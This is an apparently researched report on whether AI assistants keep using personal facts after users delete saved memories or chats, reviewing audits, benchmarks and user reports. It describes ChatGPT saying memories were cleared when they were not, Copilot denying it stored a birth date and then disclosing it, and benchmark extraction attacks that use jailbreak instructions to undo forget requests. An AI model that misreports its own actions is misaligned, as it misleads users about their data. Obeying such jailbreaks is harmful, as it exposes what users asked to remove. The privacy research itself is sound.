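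*Forgetting Without Restarting* uses a narrower standard, comparing the system after deletion with the state it would have reached if it had never received the information. By that standard, the answer "12" can stay. One method in the experiments removed all text containing the target, but it over-deleted by also removing items that would have existed anyway. The narrower standard is probably closer to what most users want, but it is harder to apply because someone has to work out what the system would have written. Rerunning the model without message 1 doesn't show what the user would have typed next.

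### What tainting misses

Deletion under this definition can also remove too little. Only replies can be tainted, because the model doesn't write the user's messages. Ohrimenko gives the example of a user who writes "I live in Paris" in one message and "I usually run next to river Seine" in another. Neither message is in the other's dependence set, so deleting the first leaves the second, which is a strong clue to where the user lives.

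Part of the solution is to start with all the messages that match the user's request instead of just one. If M is the set of these messages, Dep(M) combines their dependence sets. For Dana, M would have to include her messages about the cover letter, the interview practice and the notice period. But someone has to find these messages first, and a broader search is more likely to include unrelated ones.

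Some clues are hard to find even with a broad search, because each is harmless alone. In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote 456 secrets into long invented conversations. Each secret also had a trail of ordinary messages that revealed it only when combined. One type of trail links several people and companies. For example, a contract mentions a company, a second document shows who owns it, and notes about dinners reveal who the owner married. The researchers deleted the message that stated the secret and every memory made from it. A model given the remaining clues could still identify the secret in 85–99% of cases.

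These figures show that removing a message and everything derived from it may leave the fact recoverable. They don't measure how often this happens in ordinary chats, because the researchers designed the trails to reveal the secrets, gave the model the relevant clues, and let it choose from four answers.

### Looser versions of the rule

Ohrimenko suggests several ways to relax the definition. The simplest is to delete only the replies that had the message directly in their context. In the Paris conversation, this gives the same result as the full rule because every affected reply had the message directly in its context. It fails with the sliding window, where reply 8 received the location through reply 4 and so would not be deleted.

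A system could instead follow the chain for a fixed number of steps. Two steps would reach reply 8. But a fact that the model kept repeating could spread beyond any fixed limit, and a user would have no easy way to tell whether it had.

Another option is to estimate how much each message in a context influenced the reply, and to keep replies that the deleted message affected little. This would preserve the answer to the percentage question and most of Dana's recipes. But someone would have to decide how much influence is too much, a judgement the strict rule avoids. A message can also have little effect on a long reply and still leave one revealing word in it, such as "Seine".

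Finally, the software could work out the full dependence set and let the user decide what to delete. Dana could then keep her accounting notes, but she would have to read through the set, which might include every reply since March, and recognise the replies that hint at her job search without mentioning it.

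## Have deployed assistants been seen using deleted facts?

Researchers have seen ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google's Gemini use facts after someone deleted them or asked the assistant to forget them. ChatGPT users have reported similar behavior since 2025. There is less evidence about the exact case in which a user deletes a saved memory, keeps the old chat and then starts a new chat.

### Three demonstrations from August 2026

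Ohrimenko tried one deletion or request to forget on each assistant in August 2026.

| Assistant | What the user did | Where the fact came back |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with the model GPT-5.6 Sol | Asked ChatGPT in conversation to forget the fact | In the next interaction |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, with a GPT-5 chat model | Removed the fact from "Saved memories" and asked Copilot to forget it | In the last interaction |
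| Gemini, with the model 3.6 Flash | Deleted the two prompts and two replies that contained every mention of Paris | Later in the same chat |

The ChatGPT example is weak evidence about deletion controls, because the user didn't use one. The Copilot example is stronger, because the user had removed the saved memory and Copilot had said it would not retain the information.

Ohrimenko doesn't say in the written descriptions of these two examples whether the fact came back in the same chat or a new one. This matters because an assistant can repeat a fact from earlier in the same chat even with every memory feature turned off.

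In the Gemini example, the user first told Gemini to rely only on information shared in the current chat, then said "I live in Paris" and asked about a nearby river, swimming and museums. After the user deleted the messages that named Paris, a reply about swimming in the Seine and a list of museums beginning with the Louvre remained. The user then asked for a job application paragraph that included a preferred city, and Gemini wrote that the preferred location was Paris. Ohrimenko notes that the conversation took place outside France, so Gemini probably inferred the city from the remaining replies rather than from the user's actual location.

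Each example is a single conversation, with no matching conversation in which the user never mentioned the fact. The examples show that the behavior can occur, but not how often. Ohrimenko reported them to the companies, which acknowledged her reports and her planned publication date. She doesn't mention any fix.

### An audit after full deletion

In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) came closer to a direct test. In June and July 2026, they audited free accounts on ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika, a companion chatbot. They invented two users with 83 personal details each, such as a medical condition or a job promotion, and made the details unusual enough that a model would be unlikely to guess them.

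One set of accounts received the details in ordinary chats, with no request to remember them. Another received them in pasted text, such as an email, that happened to contain words like "remember". The researchers deleted all the chats and asked about each detail. In a later stage, they deleted the chats and the saved memories, waited 48 hours and asked again. The table gives the share of direct questions that the assistant answered with the correct detail. In each pair, the first figure is for ordinary chats and the second for pasted text.

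| Assistant | Only the chats deleted | Chats and memories deleted |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0% / 45.5% | 26.7% / 28.3% |
| Copilot | 24.8% / 33.3% | 23.8% / 1.9% |
| Gemini | 10.3% / 21.4% | 0.0% / 7.9% |
| Claude | 10.1% / 19.4% | 0.6% / 5.0% |

Replika gave the correct detail in 13.4% and 17.8% of answers after the full deletion. ChatGPT still produced details such as a history of ulcerative colitis, the approval of an H-1B work visa and an estrangement from parents.

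These results are worrying because the researchers had cleared both layers that users are usually told to clear. But there are several reasons not to read 26.7% as the share of facts ChatGPT keeps permanently.

One possible explanation is that 48 hours was too short, since some of OpenAI's deletion deadlines run to 30 days. Deletion may also have been delayed in Gemini. The researchers couldn't find a working way to delete Gemini's memories separately, so in the later stage they repeated the earlier chat-deletion procedure. Correct answers still fell from 10.3% to zero in one set of accounts and from 21.4% to 7.9% in the other. Chance could explain some of the drop, but so could a deletion that had not finished the first time.

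A steady failure rate doesn't easily explain the Copilot figures, because deleting the memories made almost no difference in one set of accounts and removed nearly everything in the other. There were only two invented users, so one deletion that failed or hadn't finished could have greatly affected the result.

Jarin and colleagues also don't report a control account that never received the details. Some of the 83 details, such as a country, a religion or whether someone is married, are easy to guess despite the unusual values. Guessing is a poor explanation for a detail like ulcerative colitis, but without a control we can't tell how much of the 26.7% came from guessing. Claude's 0.6% is too small to interpret because the model that scored the answers disagreed with human labels about 1% of the time.

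After only the chats were deleted, ChatGPT's visible list of memories contained about 40% of the 83 details, but direct questions brought out another 31% of the 83. The user could no longer open any chat containing these additional details. They may have come from the kind of hidden profile that Rehberger and Willison found in 2025, if that profile remains for some time after the chats behind it are deleted.

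In the audit, the researchers tested accounts with everything in place, with only the chats deleted, and with both chats and memories deleted. They did not test accounts with the saved memories deleted and the chats kept, which is the case this question is about.

### Reports from users

In August 2025, amageingrace, a user of the discussion site Hacker News, described a small experiment in *GPT-4o quoted deleted GPT-5 content*. The user typed a unique phrase into a chat with GPT-5, deleted the chat, and asked a vague follow-up question in a new chat with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. GPT-4o quoted the phrase exactly. The user concluded that the barrier between the two models had failed.

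ChatGPT can give the same remembered text to different models on one account, so the explanation probably doesn't lie in a barrier between models. Another commenter pointed to the setting for referencing chat history. The user ruled out memory as the cause but didn't say whether the phrase was in the saved list, or how long after the deletion the new chat began. Either a saved memory or information already drawn from the deleted chat could have supplied the phrase.

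In the same thread, a user called cameldrv describes a more serious problem, in which ChatGPT kept returning to a diagnosis that follow-up tests had ruled out. ChatGPT had judged the diagnosis likely after looking at some lab tests, and cameldrv had then asked it many questions about the treatment. Deleting the old chats, starting new ones and even changing the patient's name didn't help. Using a private chat did help, but its contents disappeared when the window closed.

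ChatGPT's improvement in the private chat suggests that it had been using something from memory. If the symptoms alone had led it to the wrong diagnosis, it would probably have reached the same diagnosis in the private chat. Cameldrv mentions deleting chats but not saved memories, so a note such as "The user is asking about treatment for condition X" may still have been saved.

*CRITICAL PRIVACY BUG*, a post that was on OpenAI's community forum by August 2026, is a user's account of deleted personal information returning in new chats. The user started by deleting saved memories in the settings, including family details, locations and physical appearance, and told ChatGPT to erase everything. The information kept coming back, and ChatGPT listed all of it when asked to audit its memory. Custom instructions didn't stop this, and the user says an automated reply dismissed the support request.

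The user thinks a faulty cache on OpenAI's servers is the cause. That is possible, but the old chats could also have supplied every item, and the user doesn't mention deleting them. The audit probably added another copy of each item.

Sometimes the deletion may never have happened. In *ChatGPT deceives users that it's cleared its memory when it hasn't*, d_el_ez (2025) reports asking ChatGPT to clear its memories. The interface showed that ChatGPT had called its memory tool, and ChatGPT said the memories were gone and listed none. When d_el_ez pressed it, ChatGPT gave 11 examples of things it "might" remember about a user, seven of which matched its actual memories. The settings page still showed all the saved memories.

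d_el_ez suspected that the model was hiding the memories on purpose. Commenters suggested simpler causes: the tool call could have failed without the model noticing, or the model could have carried on writing as an assistant with no memories would, because it had just said they were gone. The simpler causes seem more likely to me than a plan to deceive, and the post can't separate them.

In a later attempt, with memory on and chat-history reference off, ChatGPT said it had no memories but mentioned a "software engineer in climate tech", which was close to the truth. After d_el_ez turned memory off and on again, ChatGPT behaved as if it really had none.

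A commenter who had worked at You.com, an AI search company, said users could not clear everything from its memory feature by asking the assistant and had to use the settings, where they could see what was left.

### Other explanations

The most likely explanation for most of these reports is that the user missed a copy of the fact. Few people who post about a deleted fact reappearing say they checked their archived chats, files and connected apps. This explanation is also easy to test, since the fact should stop appearing once the user finds and removes the copy.

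An assistant that greets a user by name after a full deletion may have read the name from the account profile, and one that mentions the user's city may have inferred it from the internet connection. Jarin and colleagues avoided the profile problem by keeping the account details different from those of their invented users.

Delay can explain why an assistant uses a fact within days of its deletion, but it is a poor explanation after a month, so a report without dates is hard to assess.

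*RE: Data Persistence and Unauthorized Recall of User-Generated Content*, another post on OpenAI's forum, describes ChatGPT producing a manuscript's former title, down to the punctuation, after a user uploaded the manuscript. The user had given ChatGPT that title only on a different account and considered the match proof that OpenAI had kept it. But ChatGPT had just read the manuscript, which makes a lucky guess more likely than it may seem. The old title could also have been in the file's hidden properties, where word processors often store one. Since the user doesn't say how many other titles ChatGPT suggested, the match is weak evidence.

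### How to run a direct test

A direct test needs a planted secret that the assistant is unlikely to guess. Suppose the tester picks two words at random, each from its own list of 100, and tells ChatGPT, "Please remember that my sister's boat is called the Copper Heron". Even a model given both lists would have only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing the name. A boat's name works better than something resembling a passport number, because the assistants in the audit by Jarin and colleagues refused to disclose identifiers far more often than preferences.

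The tester would use new accounts with the same plan and settings, no files or connected apps, and a different boat name in each. After confirming that the name is in the saved list, the tester would randomly assign the accounts to the first four rows below. In the last row's accounts, the tester would mention that the sister has a boat without giving its name.

| Accounts | Saved memory | Original chat | What a correct answer in a new chat would suggest |
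|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing deleted | Stays | Stays | The assistant can recall the name |
| Memory deleted | Goes | Stays | The old chat, or information drawn from it, supplied the name |
| Chat deleted | Stays | Goes | The saved memory supplied the name |
| Both deleted | Goes | Goes | Another copy remains, or deletion is slow |
| Never told the name | None | No name in it | A guess, or a fault in the test |

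The main result would be the difference between the second and fourth rows. If ChatGPT gave the name in 60% of accounts where only the memory was deleted and in 10% where both the memory and the chat were deleted, the chat would account for about 50 of the 60 percentage points.

The tester has to delete the memory in the settings and ask about the boat only once, because a typed request to forget the name or an earlier question about the boat would leave another copy. Tests after three days and after 31 days need separate accounts for the same reason. If an account has a memory summary, the tester should read it on the settings page and note whether it mentions the boat.

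The final chat should include more than one kind of question, because in one case from the audit, Copilot denied storing a user's birth date when asked directly but disclosed it when prompted differently. The tester could ask for the boat's name in some accounts and for a birthday poem for the sister in others.

The number of accounts matters too. If the assistant gives the name in none of 20 accounts, the true rate could still be as high as about 14%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. With 60 accounts, the limit falls to about 5%. A test of that size would be slow for outsiders to run, though much easier for OpenAI. Jarin and colleagues needed about 400 hours to collect their data, and they had to drop xAI's assistant Grok because its bot detection blocked their software.

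Including accounts that never received the name is worth the extra work, because a model can stop giving an answer while some trace of it remains. *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?* (Ramesh, 2026) made a similar comparison with a memory system built into Gemma 3, an open model from Google. The model disclosed fewer deleted answers after the system excluded an exchange from its memory than when the model was only told to forget it. But an attack could still distinguish the edited memory from one that had never stored the exchange.

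### What happens when a user deletes a Claude chat

Claude also has a memory and a separate chat search. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude can carry remembered context into new conversations, and users on paid plans can ask it to search their past ones. Someone who deletes a memory but keeps the chat may therefore get the fact back through a search. Anthropic says the search appears in the conversation as a tool call, so the user can see when Claude has searched old chats. Users can also turn the search off.

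Whether Claude's memory changes after a user deletes a chat depends on the version. In the older version, Anthropic removes deleted chats from the "memory synthesis", the text that Claude draws from past chats, according to mythos.one, a site that summarizes Anthropic's help text. In the newer version, as in ChatGPT, memory entries made from a chat remain after the user deletes the chat. Users can view these entries by category and must delete them individually.

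According to Anthropic, a deleted chat disappears from the history at once and from the company's back-end systems within 30 days, with exceptions for legal and policy reasons. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* lists government ID numbers, criminal history and immigration status among the things Claude does not store in memory. A user who typed one of these into a chat would still have to delete the chat to remove it.

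In the audit, after Jarin and colleagues deleted all the chats but kept the memories, Claude's visible memory still contained about a quarter of the details from the ordinary chats. This is expected in the newer version, but in the older version it could mean that Claude had not yet rewritten its memory without the deleted chats.

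## How often do deleted facts survive in controlled tests?

In controlled tests, models could still produce deleted facts in between a fifth and nearly all of cases, depending mostly on what the researchers deleted and what they left in memory. The researchers built or installed the memory themselves, so they knew much more about the remaining copies than an outsider can know about those in ChatGPT.

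### BEMULA's 135 requests to forget

Xie and colleagues built BEMULA, a standard set of tasks for measuring whether an assistant's memory acts on a typed request to forget. They used a language model to write 50 long conversations between invented users and an assistant. The shortest has 96 turns, and the longest has 3,500 turns spread over dozens of sessions. The users make 135 requests to forget, of six types:

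| Type of request | Example of what the user wants forgotten | Number |
|---|---|---|
| One fact | A medical check-up in December 2024 | 32 |
| Several facts | A plan to study critical care nursing, and a cycling route | 23 |
| A whole category | All financial information | 26 |
| An inference | How long the user has lived in their home, which they never stated | 13 |
| A period of time | Everything from around June 2024 | 20 |
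| A replacement | A taste for Thai, Mexican and vegetarian restaurants, now replaced by Italian | 21 |

After each request, the scripted assistant confirms that it has forgotten the information. The memory system processes the whole conversation, including the request, and then answers questions in new sessions that contain only the question, so any fact it gives must come from memory. The setup is more like opening a new chat in ChatGPT than like Ohrimenko's Gemini example, where the fact came back in the same chat.

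### Why each conversation has a second version

Each conversation also has a version in which small talk of about the same length replaces each request and its confirmation. Everything else is identical. The researchers ask about the same facts after both versions. For example, if the user plans to study critical care nursing, the system should say so after the version without the request, and say it has no such information after the version with it.

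Without the second version, a system with a poor memory would look good at forgetting. LangMem, one of the systems tested, answered only 21.9% of the questions about the target facts when it ran on the model Qwen3-32B and nobody had asked it to forget anything. If it then failed to give a fact after a request, the most likely reason was that it had never stored the fact. Xie and colleagues therefore count a fact as forgotten only if the system could give it in the version without the request. (For replacements, they check whether the system gives the new value.)

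This rule is fair, but it makes the scores easy to misread. A fact the system never stored counts as a failure to forget, so a forgetting score of 40% doesn't mean the system revealed the other 60%.

BEMULA has 1,742 questions in five sets:

- 224 check whether the system knows the target facts when there was no request.
- 224 ask for the same facts after the request.
- 150 ask about unrelated facts, three per conversation, to catch a system that deletes too much.
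- 114 check whether the system can still learn a similar new fact.
- 1,030 try to extract the forgotten facts. They use indirect questions, role play, yes-or-no guesses, questions that combine related facts, and "jailbreak" instructions to disregard earlier deletion requests.

### Almost no request passed every test

A system passes a request only if it correctly answers every question about that request and the three questions about unrelated facts. LangMem running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did best, passing 2 of 135 requests (1.5%). SimpleMem passed one request with the same model. The other four memory systems passed none with any model.

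A system could forget many of the facts and still get a pass rate this low. To pass a request about a single fact, it must get all 11 questions right. If it had an independent 90% chance of getting each one right, it would pass only about 31% of such requests (0.9¹¹ ≈ 0.31). The scores for each set of questions are more informative. In the table below, the first figure in each pair is for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna and the second is for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

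| System | Knew the fact without a request | Forgot it on request | Kept unrelated facts | Resisted extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive RAG | 75.9% / 72.8% | 14.7% / 12.5% | 67.3% / 64.7% | 12.9% / 11.8% |
| Mem0 | 89.7% / 87.9% | 8.5% / 17.0% | 80.0% / 86.7% | 4.7% / 12.6% |
| LightMem | 92.9% / 94.6% | 17.9% / 12.9% | 88.0% / 94.0% | 18.0% / 10.4% |
| SimpleMem | 93.3% / 90.6% | 16.1% / 17.9% | 82.7% / 84.7% | 18.7% / 20.0% |
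| A-MEM | 80.4% / 73.2% | 33.0% / 29.5% | 59.3% / 54.0% | 24.7% / 21.2% |
| LangMem | 50.4% / 92.0% | 37.9% / 40.6% | 20.0% / 74.0% | 25.6% / 35.7% |
| Whole conversation in context | 84.4% / 75.0% | 26.8% / 53.6% | 73.3% / 46.0% | 27.6% / 32.9% |

The last row shows a model without a memory system for comparison. The model receives the entire conversation, so a request to forget a fact can only suppress it.

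Another language model graded the answers. Its grades matched a human's on 98 of 100 sampled items, so grading errors are unlikely to explain the low scores.

### Facts left in memory

In most of the systems, a request to forget had little or no effect on what was stored. Naive RAG, the simple system described earlier, can't delete anything. SimpleMem condenses each batch of messages into notes and never edits the notes. LightMem can merge and update its entries, but only in a separate process that doesn't run during the conversation.

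Mem0 uses a model to compare each new message with similar memories, and can then add, update or remove memories. But it rarely removed what the user had asked it to forget. With GPT-5.6-Luna, Mem0 forgot none of the facts in the single-fact requests, and its wrong answers usually stated the fact word for word. A-MEM did better because it can rewrite an old note when a related message comes in, though it can't delete notes.

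Replacements seemed to work much better. With the two models in the table, every system gave the new value at least 61.9% of the time. But the old value often remained in memory, and no system scored above 30.5% when the researchers tried to extract it. A user who tells such a system "I've moved from Seattle to Denver" would probably get restaurant tips for Denver, but Seattle would still be stored.

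Extracting a fact usually took no special skill. With these two models, indirect questions and yes-or-no guesses were almost always the most effective methods against the four systems that forgot least. Jailbreak instructions worked best against the model that had the whole conversation in its context. When that model was GPT-5.6-Luna, it resisted only 9.7% of them, probably because its only protection was the user's earlier instruction to forget. Like the forgetting scores, these scores are strict, since an attempt that fails in both versions of the conversation also counts against the system.

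### Too much deleted or withheld

LangMem was the only system that could remove notes during the conversation, and it didn't always remove the right ones. With GPT-5.6-Luna, it deleted facts that no request had mentioned, such as a user's street address, and kept only 20% of the unrelated facts. Poor storage explains part of that figure, because LangMem stored only about half of the target facts even without a request. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it stored far more and kept 74% of the unrelated facts, so the results depend on the model running the memory as well as the design.

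LangMem can remove only the notes that its search finds for the current messages, and it forgot less as the conversations got longer. With GPT-5.6-Luna, its forgetting score was 66.7% in the shortest fifth of conversations and 21.9% in the longest. This suggests that deletion may work less well in an assistant someone has used for years, although each group had only ten conversations.

A request to forget one fact can also make a model withhold others. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash failed 81 of the 150 questions about unrelated facts, even though the whole conversation was in its context. In 66 of those failures, it replied that it didn't have the information.

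BEMULA tests whether a system acts on a deletion request made in an ordinary message, so Xie and colleagues never called a system's delete function. They argue that users of real assistants can only make such requests in conversation, but ChatGPT users can also delete a saved memory in the settings. The results are evidence against relying on a typed request, but they don't show how often a fact survives when the user deletes it in the settings.

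### Secrets in a leftover summary

Saleh and colleagues report that in AfterDeleteBench, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct recovered about two thirds of the deleted secrets from a leftover summary (136 of 200 in one set of invented users and 128 of 200 in the other). It recovered none in matched runs where it had never received the secrets.

The average hides a sharp split between four kinds of secret, with 50 invented users for each kind in each set:

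| How the secret appeared in memory | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| One record stated it | 48 of 50 | 44 of 50 |
| Several records restated it | 38 of 50 | 36 of 50 |
| Related clues accompanied it | 50 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| Separate records each held a part | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

If we leave out the last kind, Qwen recovered 91% of the secrets in the first set and 85% in the second. The two-thirds figure therefore depends partly on the mix of secrets the researchers chose.

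The high rates for the other three kinds are unsurprising because the summary copied the records word for word. The researchers also put all the remaining memory into the context, so the model only had to read the secret and repeat it. When they used a memory without a summary, Qwen recovered nothing after the deletion. Putting only the more relevant half of the memory into the context made little difference, with recovery at 66.5% and 59.5%.

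The comparison with runs that never received the secret rules out guessing. But Saleh and colleagues had no runs in which the secret stayed in memory, so we can't tell how much deleting it reduced recovery, if at all.

The researchers also found that a test can easily miss a leak. Two other small open models, Mistral and Phi-3, at first scored zero because they were instructed to put the answer in one part of their reply and the scoring program checked another. When the researchers repeated the test and kept the full replies, the secret was in 77 of 104 replies from Mistral and 78 of 104 from Phi-3, although the official score was still zero. With matching instructions, the official scores rose to 72% and 75%. A report that an assistant revealed nothing is therefore more convincing if someone has read its replies.

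### When only the parts remain

A second experiment showed that splitting up a fact doesn't necessarily protect it, despite Qwen's failure with the divided secrets. Each secret was a code made of a region, a word and a number. The software stored the three parts separately, each with a label, and the model could use a public rule to join them. The complete code didn't appear anywhere in the memory.

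| Model | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 81.7% | 61.5% |
| Mistral | 99.0% | 85.6% |
| Phi-3 | 92.3% | 92.3% |

The table shows how often each model gave the exact code when asked once. Models that hadn't received the parts never gave the code. The earlier divided secrets didn't come with all the parts and a rule for combining them, which may be why Qwen recovered none of them.

When the researchers left out the number, no model produced a complete code, but the region and the word still appeared in 69 to 104 of every 104 replies. An exact-match test would count this as successful deletion. Leaving out the number is like removing the house number from a real address but keeping the street and city.

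Everyday facts rarely come with a rule for assembling them, but Zhang and colleagues showed with their clue trails that models often don't need one.

### Summaries written by a model

A test in which a model summarizes the chats is more realistic than one that copies every record, because a summary can leave things out. In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted random codes such as "XQ7-VIOLET-3829" in 50 long chat histories. The memory software then reduced each session to its key personal facts. The researchers tried to extract the codes with direct questions, indirect questions and jailbreak instructions, both before and after deletion.

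With Google's Gemma 3 12B, the code was recoverable in 21% of cases both before and after the researchers deleted only the original text. With OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, it was recoverable in 22% of cases after the deletion. Deleting the original made no measurable difference because the still-recoverable codes came from the summaries. When the software stored the full messages without summaries, deleting the original reduced recovery with Gemma from 79% to zero.

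The 20% rate is much lower than in AfterDeleteBench because the summaries had already dropped most of the codes. In a larger run with 500 histories and no deletions, switching from full messages to key facts cut Gemma's average extraction rate from 73% to 29%, but its accuracy on ordinary questions about the user fell only from 57% to 52%. A summary written to help an assistant is much more likely to keep "lives in Seattle" than a meaningless code, so the 20% figure probably understates how often an ordinary fact would survive.

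The deletion test used only 50 histories, so the true rate could be several points higher or lower. The jailbreak instructions may also have exposed codes that an ordinary user would never see.

Published accounts of the study differ on how many codes could be recovered when the software also rewrote the summaries without them. Chen and colleagues report none. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives 11% for Gemma and 10% for GPT-4o-mini, perhaps from a different version of the paper. The two accounts agree that about a fifth of the codes survived when only the original text was deleted.

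### Surviving text and surviving influence

All of these tests measure whether a fact appears in the assistant's answers. A fact can also keep affecting what the assistant does when no remaining sentence states it.

Suppose a user tells an assistant about a knee injury, and the assistant writes her a training plan with swimming and no running. She later deletes every message and memory that mentions the injury but keeps the plan. If the assistant uses the plan in a new chat, it may go on recommending swimming because of an injury that no saved text mentions.

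Xu and colleagues divide what is left after a deletion into three kinds. Content residue is text that someone can still read, such as a copied address. Behavioral residue affects later decisions, as the training plan does. Derivational residue lets someone reconstruct the fact from a summary or something else derived from it, much as the models in AfterDeleteBench reconstructed the codes. They point out that deleting the original record removes only the content residue in that one place.

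A deleted fact's influence on an answer is harder to measure than its appearance in the text. An assistant asked "Do I have a knee injury?" might answer "I don't know" but still write an exercise plan that avoids running. To detect this, a tester would have to replay the same history without the injury and compare the two plans. Xu and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison.

BEMULA can't show how often a deleted fact continues to affect advice, because the user mentions the fact in both versions of the conversation. AfterDeleteBench has the right kind of comparison, with runs that never received the secret, but its secret is a random code, which gives an assistant little reason to change its advice. Xu and colleagues' review found no direct study of deletion that covered plans, tool outputs, shared memory and separate agents together. The percentages in this section therefore measure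 only how often a model could still state a deleted fact.

### Answers removed from the model's weights

A model can also hold information in its weights, the internal numbers that developers adjust in training. Removing information from the weights is called unlearning. In *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether an external memory could undo unlearning. They started with versions of two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, that had been trained on facts about 200 invented authors. They used three unlearning methods to remove what the models had learned about ten of them and then connected each model to Mem0.

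The researchers scored answers by how many words they shared with the correct answer:

F1 = 2 × shared words ÷ (words in the answer + words in the correct answer)

An identical answer scores 100%, and one with no words in common scores zero. For the ten authors, adding memory raised the average score in five of the six combinations of model and method:

| Unlearning method | Llama without / with memory | Qwen without / with memory |
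|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 43.5% / 44.7% | 20.9% / 22.0% |
| KL minimization | 47.9% / 45.9% | 16.8% / 30.1% |
| Negative preference optimization | 27.0% / 32.1% | 21.9% / 27.5% |

Lin and colleagues conclude that memory can restore answers removed from the weights. But they also state in a note that the memory held no record of the authors the models were supposed to forget. If that is right, the memory couldn't have supplied the missing facts directly.

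The higher scores could instead come from the models learning to phrase their answers more like the correct ones, which would raise the number of shared words even if the facts were wrong. They may have learned this from the records of the other authors, whose average score rose from 34.9% to 56.8% with memory. After receiving memory, Qwen correctly said that one author's mother was a zoologist, but a single example isn't enough to show why the scores rose. An external memory that contains a fact can supply it to a model that has unlearned it, but this experiment doesn't clearly show that happening.

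It also barely applies to someone who deletes a saved memory in ChatGPT, because a fact from private chats wouldn't normally be in the model's weights.

### What carries over to ChatGPT

None of these experiments used ChatGPT's memory, so the percentages are not estimates for it. Most of the deletion experiments used small models and random codes. BEMULA is more realistic because it used everyday facts and a recent OpenAI model, but the memory systems it tested are tools for researchers and developers. ChatGPT's software may handle a request to forget better or worse than they do.

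The way facts survive in leftover copies carries over to ChatGPT. How often a fact comes back from a summary depends on whether the summary kept it and whether the summary reaches the context, and both could be very different there.

The researchers also didn't test how the memory would change over days or weeks. In ChatGPT, a deleted fact could disappear from the memory summary a week later, or return to it. And because the researchers asked for the facts directly, their results don't measure how often ChatGPT would bring up a deleted fact unprompted.

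AfterDeleteBench and the study by Chen and colleagues also differ from deleting a saved memory in ChatGPT. The researchers deleted the original and left a derived copy. A saved memory is itself a derived copy, so a user who deletes it leaves the original chat in place. It is uncertain whether ChatGPT will find the old message when it becomes relevant.

BEMULA offers a rough comparison in its tests of naive RAG, which keeps every message and looks up five for each question. With no requests to forget, it correctly answered 73% to 76% of the questions about the target facts, depending on the model. Even a basic search through old messages can therefore usually find a fact when someone asks for it directly. The invented users had mentioned each fact about two and a half times on average, so a fact mentioned only once, years ago, might be harder to find.

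## Should deleting a saved memory also delete the chats behind it?

Deleting a saved memory probably shouldn't automatically delete the chats behind it, because users often want to remove the memory but keep the conversation. But many people who delete a memory want ChatGPT to stop using the fact, and deleting the memory doesn't guarantee that. A better design would stop ChatGPT from using the fact wherever it is stored, then let the user decide whether to delete the chats too.

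### Three meanings of "delete"

Dana wanted to keep her old job search from coming up while she shared her screen. That only requires ChatGPT to stop using the fact, not to delete her chats.

If a colleague could open her account and read her chat history, she would need the fact deleted from every memory layer. If she feared that her employer might obtain OpenAI's records in a lawsuit, she would want the company to keep no copy of it.

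| What the user wants | What the company has to do | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT stops using the fact | Keep the fact out of the context of new replies | Every stored copy |
| The fact leaves every layer | Remove the source message and every derived copy | Logs, backups and copies kept for legal reasons |
| The company holds no copy | Erase those remaining copies as well | Copies outside the company, such as an email in Gmail |

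An assistant can stop repeating a fact without removing it from memory, as Ramesh points out, so Dana can't tell from its silence whether the copies are gone.

Deleting a saved memory may not achieve any of the three, because the March chat remains. "Don't mention this again" is closer to what Dana wants, though OpenAI promises only fewer references to it.

### Why users may want to keep the chats

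People delete saved memories for reasons that have little to do with the conversations behind them. A user who returns from Singapore may delete the note about the trip because it's out of date, but still want the chat with the hotel addresses. ChatGPT writes most of these notes without being asked, so deleting trivial or mistaken ones is routine. If deleting a note also deleted the chats behind it, this cleanup would be risky, since removing "The user's name is Dana" could delete hundreds of chats.

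Deleting the chat behind a saved memory does the most harm when the chat is long. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *What should AI forget?*, tested a memory system called FENCE, which keeps a whole conversation out of memory when it touches on a subject the user has marked as sensitive. One of the 15 participants called this "not ideal", because a long-running chat can hold months or years of unrelated material. Deleting such a chat would be worse, because the user would also lose the text.

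OpenAI has also documented the separation since it announced memory in 2024. One of its help pages recommends saved memories for "anything you want it to always keep in mind". By that description, a saved memory is a standing reminder, and a user who deletes it removes the reminder without deciding whether to delete the chat.

Some ChatGPT users want more separation between saved memories and chat history. In the thread *Restore “Reference Chat History” Toggle When Using Saved Memories*, one user wanted ChatGPT to remember only what they had told it to remember. Another complained that without the separate chat-history switch, they had to copy the same information into every project by hand.

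Willison objected that he had lost control of the context. He tries a lot of silly things with language models, and he didn't want his fondness for dogs in pelican costumes to affect his work. He asked for memory that stayed within a project, or a checkbox on each chat. OpenAI released project-only memory on August 22, 2025. Both he and the users in the thread wanted to keep their chats and choose which ones ChatGPT could draw on.

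### What people expect to happen

The main argument for linked deletion is that the delete button misleads people. Someone who deletes "The user is looking for a new job" will assume that ChatGPT no longer knows about the job search. OpenAI corrects this assumption on its help page, which people may not read.

Xu and colleagues watched what people do when they want an assistant to forget something. Each participant received an invented situation, based on something they had once wanted an AI to forget, and sent it to a prototype assistant. The account already held 12 saved memories and eight earlier conversations. The researchers then asked participants to assume they didn't want the information kept, and let them do whatever they thought appropriate.

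With ordinary memory controls, only three of the 15 participants found the memory settings. Seven typed a request to forget, and two deleted the conversation. The rest tried something else or took no action the researchers could classify. One participant deleted both the memories and the conversation to "cover my bases", but still wasn't sure whether the assistant could use the content.

Another participant asked the assistant to forget a phone number, received a confirmation, and then tested it by asking for the number. The assistant claimed not to remember, but the number was still visible further up in the chat, and the participant said, "I don't believe it."

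The participants used an unfamiliar prototype for about an hour, so the figures aren't estimates for ChatGPT users, who may know their own settings better. But the results show that clear wording in the settings wouldn't help everyone, because many people never reach them.

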